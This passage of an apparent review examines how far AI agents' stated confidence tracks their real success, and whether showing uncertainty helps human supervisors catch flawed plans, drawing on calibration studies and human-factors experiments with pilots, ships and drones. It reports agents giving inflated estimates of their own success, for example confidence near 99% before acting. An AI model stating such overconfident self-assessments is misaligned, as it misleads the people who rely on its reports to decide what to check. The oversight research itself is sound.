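Newer models are also overconfident, but some less so. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting, and compared the estimates with results over 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on these tasks, was 13 to 15 points too confident, while Qwen3.5-9B was 38 to 41 points too confident. On one task both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

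In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), GPT-5.5's estimates of whether it could complete 46 command-line tasks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19. This fell to 0.14 with a revised set-up, a change small enough to be due to chance. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% were right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller than in the coding experiment, but scores that are nearly all the same can't help a supervisor decide which answers to check.

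Models are better calibrated on questions than on agent tasks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07, close to a human tester's 0.05. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.14 on the same benchmark, but 0.37 when it assessed finished code in a study by Kaddour and colleagues. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 75% of the questions correctly but solved only 27% of the coding tasks.

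Overconfidence by itself is fairly easy to correct if past results are available. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 with a standard formula that rescales the estimates. But rescaling can't improve the order in which estimates rank plans. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated the Llama agent's forecasts, the ECE fell below 0.001 but the AUROC was 0.50. The corrected forecasts were practically the same for every run, so a supervisor could use them to estimate how often the agent fails but not to identify which runs were likely to fail.

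### Confidence at the step that goes wrong

Lin and colleagues also recorded stated confidence at the first error of each ALFWorld run. It averaged 0.86 across the Qwen agent's 201 runs with an error and 0.84 across the Llama agent's 258. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's.

High confidence in a single step is reasonable in itself, because most steps were correct. The Llama agent got about 96% of its steps right, and its confidence was 11 to 13 points lower than that near the start and end of its runs. Its usual confidence was therefore roughly 0.84, and the problem is that it stayed there when the agent made its first error. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

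Token probabilities have a similar limitation. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) calculated 14 measures from the token probabilities of agents built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. Together, the measures distinguished failed from successful runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 on tasks in simulated apps. The researchers then replayed the runs and inserted help at each step in turn, producing about 82,000 continuations across three sets of tasks.

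Help rarely did the most good at the steps with the most uncertainty. When the help was advice based on past failures, even the best uncertainty measure had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the improvement. The help came from software, and a person might have done better, for example by spotting an error several steps after it happened. A measure that can identify a doubtful run may not help people decide where in that run to step in.

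### Why models state high confidence

One explanation, from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is that most tests of language models reward guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model optimised for such tests should always guess.

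"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Agents also have an incentive to guess, since tests on command-line tasks usually report only a success rate. A travel agent that stopped to ask for the workshop's date might score no better than one that booked the wrong week.

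This explains why a model guesses, but not why it reports high confidence in the guess. A model could answer every question and still report 10% confidence when it was unsure. The high confidence may come partly from the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Lin and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training on human feedback could make the models more overconfident and their stated confidence less reliable.

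Matsnev suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. Kaddour and colleagues saw something similar when copies of a model judged finished code. On one browser task, a copy estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began, because it might not know the name of a required setting. Another copy saw plausible-looking code and estimated 82%, but the code failed. Commitment to a chosen action can't fully explain such high estimates, though, because Gemini's average estimate was 99% before it had done anything.

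Favouritism towards a model's own work is also not the explanation. In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's code higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. General optimism doesn't fit well either. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents, including recent ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tended to overestimate how long tasks would take.

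Developers can add a reward for accurate confidence to training that otherwise rewards only correct answers. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Stating the true chance of success gives the lowest average penalty. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

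*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies this idea to whole tasks. It trains an agent's confidence at each step to predict whether the task will succeed, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal. This training requires many runs with known outcomes. Automated tests easily provide those outcomes for programming tasks, but for a trip to Lisbon someone would have to find out whether the traveller arrived in the right week.

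## Showing uncertainty to operators of aircraft, ships and vehicles

Pilots, ship navigators and operators of unmanned vehicles worked with fallible automated advice long before anyone supervised a language-model agent. Human-factors researchers have tested whether such people, or students doing simplified versions of their jobs, judge the advice better when they can see how uncertain it is. The researchers often scripted the uncertainty information themselves and made it accurate, but a real planner's estimates may be inaccurate. The experiments therefore mostly test whether people can use accurate estimates, rather than how they cope with poor ones.

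### Reliability, reasons and confidence

Researchers use "transparency" for anything that helps an operator understand what automation is doing and why. The term covers three kinds of information, which experiments often bundle together. For the Lisbon trip, they might look like this:

- **Overall reliability:** "This program gets 94% of bookings right."
- **Reasons:** "The date is 12 May because last year's workshop opened on 12 May."
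- **Confidence in the case at hand:** "There is a 75% chance that the workshop opens on 12 May."

A reliability figure is the same for every step, so it can help the traveller decide how much to check but not which steps to check. People may also not believe the figure. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people managed a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some people that the aid was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. Those told the true figure still underestimated the aid, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates.

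A reason may expose the flaw directly. If the traveller reads that the date comes from last year's workshop, she knows what to look up and doesn't need a probability. But a reason can also persuade her that the program checked its plan carefully. A low confidence score makes the date stand out from the steps that are almost certain, but doesn't explain why it is doubtful. If an experiment adds reasons and confidence scores together and people do better, it can't show which of the two helped.

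### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the right response depends on where the ice has formed. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two kinds of automated help with this problem. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands.

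Unlike these displays, the one tested in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) showed how far to believe the aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half of them learned only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current performance.

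The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than the pilots given a reliability figure.

Pilots may have stalled less often because they rejected more of the wrong advice from the start, or because they followed it but abandoned it sooner. The reversals suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the decrease. A pilot who has chosen the wrong response can feel the aircraft behaving badly, and low confidence in the aid gives her a reason to blame the advice.

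Supervisors of AI planners could benefit in the same way while a plan is running. When the hotel rejected the discount code, a low confidence score beside the date might have led the traveller to suspect the date instead of the code. By then, however, she had already paid for the flights. McGuirl and Sarter's results are therefore stronger evidence for showing confidence during a task than for showing it when someone approves a plan.

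### Choosing between a planner's proposals

In 2014 Jessie Chen and others proposed a model of what an autonomous agent should show its operator. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 its predictions, including the chance of success and any uncertainty. Because level 3 includes both predictions and their uncertainty, experimenters have had to decide whether to show the two together or separately.

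*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment using the model that most closely resembles the task of approving an AI planner's proposals. Participants directed a team of unmanned vehicles of different types. For each mission, the planner recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of each eight, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence message or the commander's intentions.

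At the lowest level, participants saw only the basic plan. The middle level added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a chart. The highest level also marked what was uncertain by making parts of the chart and the vehicle icons see-through and by adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The acceptance and rejection rates below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of five such studies for Australia's defence research agency. The rates in the first row are derived from the increases that Bhaskara reports, and *d'* from the average rates.

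| What participants saw | Sound recommendations accepted | Flawed recommendations rejected | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 0.83 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.57 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 |

Adding uncertainty information led people to reject significantly more of the flawed recommendations, by 14 percentage points, without rejecting more of the sound ones. Response times and workload did not rise. This is the best evidence from unmanned-vehicle research that showing uncertainty can help people tell flawed recommendations from sound ones. Clara, by contrast, caught more flawed plans only by becoming stricter with all plans.

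The improvement is modest in absolute terms. Each person saw only three flawed recommendations at each level, so 14 points amounts to about two extra catches for every five people. It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from showing uncertainty. A sentence about fog might prompt someone to think about the weather even without any mention of doubt, so a neutral sentence such as "Fog can affect speed" would have been a useful comparison. No one saw the uncertainty without the reasons, so the experiment can't show whether it would have worked alone.

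Rejecting a recommendation was also unusually easy, because plan B was ready. The traveller has no second itinerary, so if she rejects the plan, she has to find out what is wrong with it or ask the program to start again.

The error rate in this experiment was also high, with three plans in eight flawed. Suppose a display marks 80% of flawed plans as doubtful, along with 20% of sound ones. At the experiment's error rate, about 71% of the marked plans would be flawed. If only one plan in fifty were flawed, that figure would drop to about 8%. Most of the warnings would then be false alarms, and people can learn to ignore a display that produces too many of them.

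### When more information doesn't help

Other experiments with unmanned vehicles have had less encouraging results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers and others evaluated a similar interface. Participants saw the planner's reasons, then its reasons with the projected success of each plan, and then both with a statement of uncertainty. In one such statement, participants read that the length of a search was uncertain and that "the agent assumes that the man will be found quickly."

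That statement includes an assumption as well as a doubt, which the Lisbon plan did not do for the workshop's date. Bhaskara reports that people accepted sound recommendations most often when they saw these statements, but not whether the difference was statistically significant. People also rated this version the least usable. A higher acceptance rate for sound recommendations is evidence of better discrimination only if people also reject flawed ones at least as often.

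Extra information can cancel the benefit of an explanation. In an experiment by Wright and others that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy and decided whether to accept an agent's suggested route changes. They accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, than when it gave none. The improvement disappeared when the agent also showed how long ago the fog report had arrived.

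The age of a report matters because an hour-old report of fog may be out of date, but the display left participants to work out what an hour meant for the route. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that this ambiguous information increased people's effort and their complacent behaviour. Physiological measures showed the extra effort, but the overall workload questionnaire did not. This is a reason to be careful with claims, based on questionnaires alone, that a display adds no workload.

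A study by Selkowitz and others measured understanding instead of decisions. People watched a robot travel with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about what it was doing, why, and what would happen next. Bhaskara reports that showing the robot's predicted outcomes improved their answers about its reasoning and the future. Adding uncertainty to the predictions did not improve the answers further.

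Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, addressed the bundling problem by examining transparency and confidence information separately, and whether the two interacted, in another task with unmanned vehicles. According to the paper's full title, transparency made people's use of the automation more accurate, but confidence information did not. This is a more direct test than adding uncertainty on top of everything else, and it counts against treating Mercado and colleagues' result as a general rule.

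Mercado and colleagues found that people trusted the planner's decisions more at the highest level of transparency than at the lowest. But *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further, and *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) warns that showing it may reduce trust and usability. A display that lowers trust is still useful if it helps supervisors catch more of the planner's mistakes, although they may be tempted to turn it off.

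### A collision-avoidance aid at sea

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested explanations and confidence scores in separate experiments. Psychology students steered a simulated ship that was on a collision course with another. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. After each trial, they received a combined score for safety, efficiency and following the rules of navigation.

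In the experiment on confidence, only some of the 56 students saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. Everyone received a similar explanation of how Caskade worked, so the score was the main difference between the groups. Of the 32 recommendations to turn, 24 were right. Pharmer and colleagues made Caskade less confident and less accurate on problems where the safer turn was harder to identify.

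| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 80.6% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 (73%) | 73.4% |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 (58%) | 64.3% |

The scores made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw the scores followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations and 76.2% of the right ones. Students who did not see them followed 51.3% and 74.5%. Calculated from these averages, *d'*, a measure of how well students told right recommendations from wrong ones, was about 0.44 with the scores and 0.63 without them, so there is no sign that the scores helped students tell them apart.

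The experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect, though. Participants followed wrong advice about 9 points more often with the scores than without them, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8 points less often to 26 points more often. A benefit as large as the one Mercado and colleagues found would be hard to reconcile with this result, but a smaller benefit would be consistent with it.

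The scores may also have been too similar to be useful. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while Caskade's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%. A student who took the scores literally, and expected to choose correctly less than 65% of the time on her own, would do best to follow every recommendation, so the differences between scores could not improve her decisions.

This depends partly on what else she can do. The students could follow or reject the recommendation but had no separate source to consult, whereas the traveller can look up the date. If a one-minute check costs €1 and would reliably prevent a loss of €400, the cost-benefit rule for checking makes it worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.25%. A date with a score of 75% is therefore well worth checking, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong. The possible loss on the airport car is €30, so checking is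 worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above about 3.3%. With a score of 99%, she would not need to check it.

What counted as wrong advice is also unclear. When Caskade was wrong, ships passed about 56 to 58 pixels apart if students followed its advice, but only about 21 pixels apart if they rejected it. Caskade weighed efficiency and navigation rules as well as distance, so its advice could be wrong overall without being less safe. But if following the wrong advice usually kept the ships further apart, some students may have had a sensible reason to follow it.

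The other experiment concerned explanations. A 2020 study had found that students often rejected Caskade's advice to turn left, because the navigation rules they had learned favoured turning right. Pharmer and colleagues changed Caskade to take these rules into account, and told 72 new students that it did. Compliance with correct advice to turn left rose from 48% to 61%, while compliance with wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%.

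The explanation may not have caused those changes. The new students differed from the old ones, and Caskade itself had changed, so its advice may have been better suited to the task. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to give every student the new Caskade and explain it to only half of them. They also contradict themselves on safety, first reporting that ships kept further apart than in the 2020 study and later concluding that the distance was the same.

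### What the reviews combine

Reviews of automation transparency are more positive than the experiments on confidence alone. Pharmer and colleagues cite two reviews, from 2020 and 2024, that found transparency generally helpful, and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and others that found it improved accuracy and speed. They call the effect on accuracy large in one place and small to medium in another, so its size is uncertain.

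These averages are weak evidence about uncertainty displays. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the meta-analysis covered displays of the raw data behind a recommendation and instructions about how an algorithm works, as well as confidence ratings. The average could show a benefit even if raw data helped a great deal and confidence ratings hardly helped. Bhaskara's review separates these kinds of information and finds that most of the improvement in performance came from showing reasons. Adding forecasts or uncertainty did not reliably improve performance further, except in Mercado and colleagues' experiment.

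Better accuracy may also come from greater compliance. In the meta-analysis, transparency made people depend more on automation. If the automation is usually better than they are, this raises accuracy even if they are no better at recognising its mistakes.

The drone audit by Nguyen and colleagues shows how this can happen. The dashboard of explanations raised agreement with the AI from 74% to 86%, and accuracy from 62% to 74%. With the chatbot, agreement was 89% and accuracy 71%. But the AI was right about 14 of the 20 alerts, so someone who agreed with it every time would have scored 70%. Most of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from agreeing more often, which fits the finding that people with explanations were less likely to stick to their own correct judgements.

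### Why uncertainty helped some operators and not others

The most promising explanation is that a warning helps when people can check what it warns them about. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, mission messages could show participants why a recommendation was wrong. The pilots could see and feel how the aircraft responded. But the students on the simulated ship could only look again at the two courses they had already been watching.

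Drivers of automated cars can also check the automation against what they see on the road. Pharmer and colleagues cite experiments by Beller et al. (2013) and Kunze et al. (2019) among the studies that found benefits from showing the automation's uncertainty. A driver who sees the car's confidence drop can look at the road, which may reveal roadworks or faded lane markings. The display can help without identifying the problem, as long as it makes her look up in time. When the supervisor of an AI planner looks up from other work at a list of completed bookings, she can't see what has gone wrong in the same way.

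Tatasciore and colleagues' result is a problem for this explanation, because if people needed only something to check, confidence information should have helped when the automation was also transparent. One possible answer is that transparency mostly lets people see the planner's reasoning, while many errors can be found only by comparing the plan with outside information. Someone who read the reasoning behind the Lisbon plan would learn that the date was a guess, but not that it was wrong.

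Time pressure alone is a less convincing explanation. The students had only eight seconds, but pilots dealing with ice were also short of time and still benefited. The timing of the information may matter more. The pilots saw the system's confidence continually and could take it in before they had to act, while the students received a score with each recommendation. A supervisor approving a plan can usually take as long as she likes, though a queue of other requests may make her hurry.

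People may rely on automation either more or less when a task is harder. Zhang and colleagues note that people in earlier research often relied on it more, but the students at sea followed Caskade less on harder problems. Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from feedback that the aid was less reliable on these problems. If so, they already had some sense of when to doubt it, and the score added little. A score should be more useful when a doubtful plan looks just like a sound one, as the Lisbon plan did.

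Training may matter as well. The pilots were instructors, while the students learned the rules of navigation at the start of a 45-minute online session. An expert who sees a low score is more likely to know what to check next. Pharmer and colleagues acknowledge that professional navigators might use the information differently. But the icing and ship experiments also differed in their displays, tasks and sources of feedback, so it's unclear how much of the difference in their results was due to expertise.

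A direct test would give supervisors the same plans and independently vary whether they see a confidence score for each step and whether they can open the evidence behind it. If checking is what makes the score useful, *d'* should rise most for people who have both. The researchers should also record what people open, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured how often operators verified automated advice, and *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) examined response time, workload and trust calibration in a base-defence task. Using both sets of measures, researchers could tell whether people ignored a low score or noticed it and looked in the wrong place.

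## Showing uncertainty in AI assistants and agents

The ship's aid printed a percentage beside its advice. A language model gives its advice in sentences, so it can also express uncertainty in words, highlight uncertain phrases or list alternatives. Researchers have compared several of these formats in experiments with chatbots, but rarely with agents that take actions.

### Choosing a format

The table applies four formats to the date in the Lisbon plan.

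| Format | What the traveller would see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "I'm not sure, but the workshop seems to open on 12 May." | "Not sure" could mean 80% or 40% |
| Number | "12 May (75%)" | It looks precise even if the estimate is poor |
| Highlighting | "12 May" shaded in red | It marks a doubt without explaining it |
| Set of options | "12 May or 19 May" | A set with only one date looks certain |

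Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, note that people tend to find words more intuitive, while even experts often misread numbers and charts. Unlike the other formats, a set gives the traveller an alternative to compare. In the earlier example of conformal prediction, the set included 19 May, so she would see the right date and might recognise it. But if that date had scored below the cutoff, the set would have contained only 12 May, and she would have seen no sign of doubt.

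A designer also has to decide what each score covers. If the traveller sees a score of 75% for the whole trip, she knows to be careful but not where to look. Scores for each step could help her find the problem with the date, but only if each step is scored as if the earlier steps were right. Otherwise the doubt about the date also lowers the score of every step that depends on it, and she can't tell which one to check.

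Uncertainty scores can also cover single words, with the uncertain words shaded. These scores usually come from token probabilities, so an agent that mistakenly copied last year's date, "12 May", with near certainty would not shade it.

Finally, the uncertainty display can appear with the plan or after the supervisor has formed her own view. A supervisor who already has a date in mind can use a low confidence score to decide between her date and the agent's. But most supervisors read the plan first, and a score shown with it may be their only reason to doubt it.

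### Reading confidence from fluent text

Many assistants show no confidence score, so people judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. In its first experiment, 122 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o with the models' ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

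The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw. This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' explanations left out most of the information in their token probabilities about which answers were right.

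In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that expressed low, medium or high confidence, in phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with the confidence expressed, so they understood the phrases roughly as intended. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A travel plan that gives a reason for every step might gain the traveller's confidence in the same way.

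Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, so nobody used an assistant that hedged when it was unsure. For these responses, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. But when people answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, their accuracy did not improve.

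Participants in the multiple-choice experiments had little to improve the model's answers with. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if a person has no better answer. The traveller can find a better one on the organisers' web page, so an honest hedge might help her more than it helped these participants.

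### Hedges in the first person

Kim and colleagues tested hedges on people who were free to look things up. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. 114 people answered without AI, and the rest saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant as it was in July 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

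The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated as their agreement with the AI minus their accuracy, plus 50 percentage points, because half the AI's answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | about 67% | about 5% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | about 52% | about 2% |
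| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | about 60% | about 5% |

The last two columns are rough because the published averages are estimates from a statistical model. Their direction agrees with an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, who attribute the gain in accuracy to less overreliance on wrong answers. Only the first-person hedges had a significant effect on agreement and accuracy. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the study does not establish that first-person hedges work better than general ones.

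Random hedges helped people reject wrong answers, possibly by making them more careful with the whole system. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of hedged answers and 73.6% of unhedged ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In this they resemble the group with shuffled scores in the fair test described earlier. On this explanation, the hedges acted as a general warning, which could help people tell right answers from wrong ones because they had a way to find out which were wrong.

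Using the AI had lowered people's accuracy, and first-person hedges only brought it back to about the level of people without the AI. That group was right 74.2% of the time, slightly more often than people who saw first-person hedges. People without the AI drew on their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged answers and 27% for those who saw first-person hedges. The increase from 19% to 27% was not statistically significant.

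The hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so part of the effect may have come from removing that direct answer. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, which is a drawback for the developer.

### Scores for the answer, the step and the word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how detailed an uncertainty display should be. The researchers randomly assigned 192 people to four groups of 48. None worked in medicine, and nearly all had a degree. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

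The groups saw different amounts of detail:

- The control group saw no uncertainty.
- The whole-answer group saw a bar with one uncertainty score, which the model had stated itself.
- The step group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score that the model had stated for each.
- The word group saw uncertain words shaded in red, based on token probabilities, and could adjust how many words the display marked.

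The rates below come from the acceptance rates that Villavicencio and colleagues report, and *d'* is calculated from them.

| Group | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answered correctly | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% | 0.60 |
| Each step | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% | 0.87 |
| Each word | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% | 1.02 |

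None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The standard error of a difference in *d'* between two groups is about 0.2 even if every decision is independent, so chance could explain each display's difference from the control group.

Word-level shading significantly raised agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. People became more compliant, accepting more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Their *d'*, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was also slightly higher. This is not good evidence that they became more discerning, because a table in the same paper gives somewhat different acceptance rates, which yield a *d'* of 0.97 for the word group and 0.99 for the control group.

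Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people. If the display shades a few words, readers may assume the others have been confirmed, although token probabilities are an imperfect guide to whether a claim is true. Some participants used the shading to decide what to verify, while others called it "visual noise".

The whole-answer score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed with the AI or checked it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) similarly reports that people using a prototype for planning nurses' shifts felt less sure of their decisions when the forecasts showed uncertainty. Their confidence had no significant relation to how well they did the task, so making people less confident does not necessarily improve their judgment.

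### What step-level scores suggest for plans

The step group's results are the most relevant to plans, because step-level scores are an obvious way to annotate a plan. People who saw the diagram checked outside sources less than the control group did. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%, and opened links on 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. They were also more likely to say they had based their answers on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the scores as a kind of internal check in place of an external one.

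Less checking did not lead to more errors here. The step group accepted about the same share of wrong answers as the control group, and its searches were better aimed. People in the step group searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. One could therefore read the result as a saving in effort. (The figures for links are harder to interpret, because a breakdown gives rates of 11.8% and 20.4%, which do not fit an overall rate of 31.8%.)

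In a plan, this saving could be dangerous. Suppose the travel program gives 12 May a score of 95% because last year's page states the date clearly. The traveller skims eight high scores and approves the plan. She takes the scores as evidence that the plan is reliable, so she sees less reason to open the organisers' page.

The experiment makes this plausible but does not demonstrate it. Its "steps" were arguments for or against a single answer, whereas the steps of a plan are actions that depend on one another. Participants did not watch an agent act, and no wrong answer cost money or damaged a project. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model for late 2026, and better scores might have directed people to more of the errors.

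The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of detail, because the three displays differed in their appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, as well as in how much text each score covered. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since designers would use different methods for words and whole answers. But it is still unclear whether people checked less because they saw step-level scores or a clear diagram of the reasoning. Testing a diagram without scores would help to separate the two explanations.

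### Other experiments with confidence scores

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six aids, such as an explanation or the AI's confidence, on people who had already formed a view. Each of 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of the aids.

Their counts show that people were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones before any aid appeared. People gave up a right first answer 46% of the time when the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong first answer 42% of the time when the AI was right.

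The 18 people who could see both the AI's confidence and their own became significantly more accurate, while their trust did not change significantly. This is encouraging, but the improvement in accuracy alone doesn't show that overreliance fell. The AI was right in about 78% of cases and people working alone in about 65%, so anyone who agreed with the AI more often would probably have become more accurate. The group was also small.

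How well confidence scores are calibrated also appears to matter. In an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI whose confidence scores were well calibrated in some cases and badly calibrated in others. Well-calibrated scores significantly improved the accuracy of their decisions, by about 20%. Such scores may be particularly useful for logic puzzles, because a person who sees a low score can work through the puzzle again.

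Highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output has worked better elsewhere than it did with medical questions. Kim and colleagues cite experiments with such highlighting by Vasconcelos et al. on computer code and Spatharioti et al. on search, and they consider the approach promising, particularly when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

### From answers to agents that act

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people supervised a language-model agent as it worked and only some of them saw its confidence in a plan or step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists this as an open question and calls for user studies of which signals, such as confidence percentages or clarifying questions from the agent, lead people to rely on agents appropriately.

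Everyday use also provides little evidence on whether showing uncertainty reduces overreliance. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that the agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that users typically caught errors only by inspecting the output.

The experiments closest to this question varied something other than whether the AI showed uncertainty. One, by He and colleagues, varied whether people could edit a plan or step in. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants judged plans and then saw a plan's consequences, read an explanation or received a refined version, depending on the planner. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) varied when people confirmed an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed an agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors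 faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

Some findings from question answering probably apply to planning too. Someone who takes a long explanation as a sign of competence will likely see a long plan the same way. Hedges should also make supervisors more careful, at least at first. Supervisors could also rely on confidence scores instead of outside checks when judging plans, as people seem to have done with answers.

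Confidence scores may be less reliable for agents than for models answering questions. The models' hidden confidence had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on Steyvers and colleagues' questions, but Kaddour and colleagues found coding agents overconfident and barely able to predict their own failures. *CURA* (2026) reports that confidence based on token probabilities did not predict which runs failed when an agent operated a desktop computer. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure on long tasks. It found the same trend whether the agent stated its confidence within each action, just before it or in a separate request. If these results hold generally, the scores would help a supervisor least at the start of a task, when she could still prevent damage.

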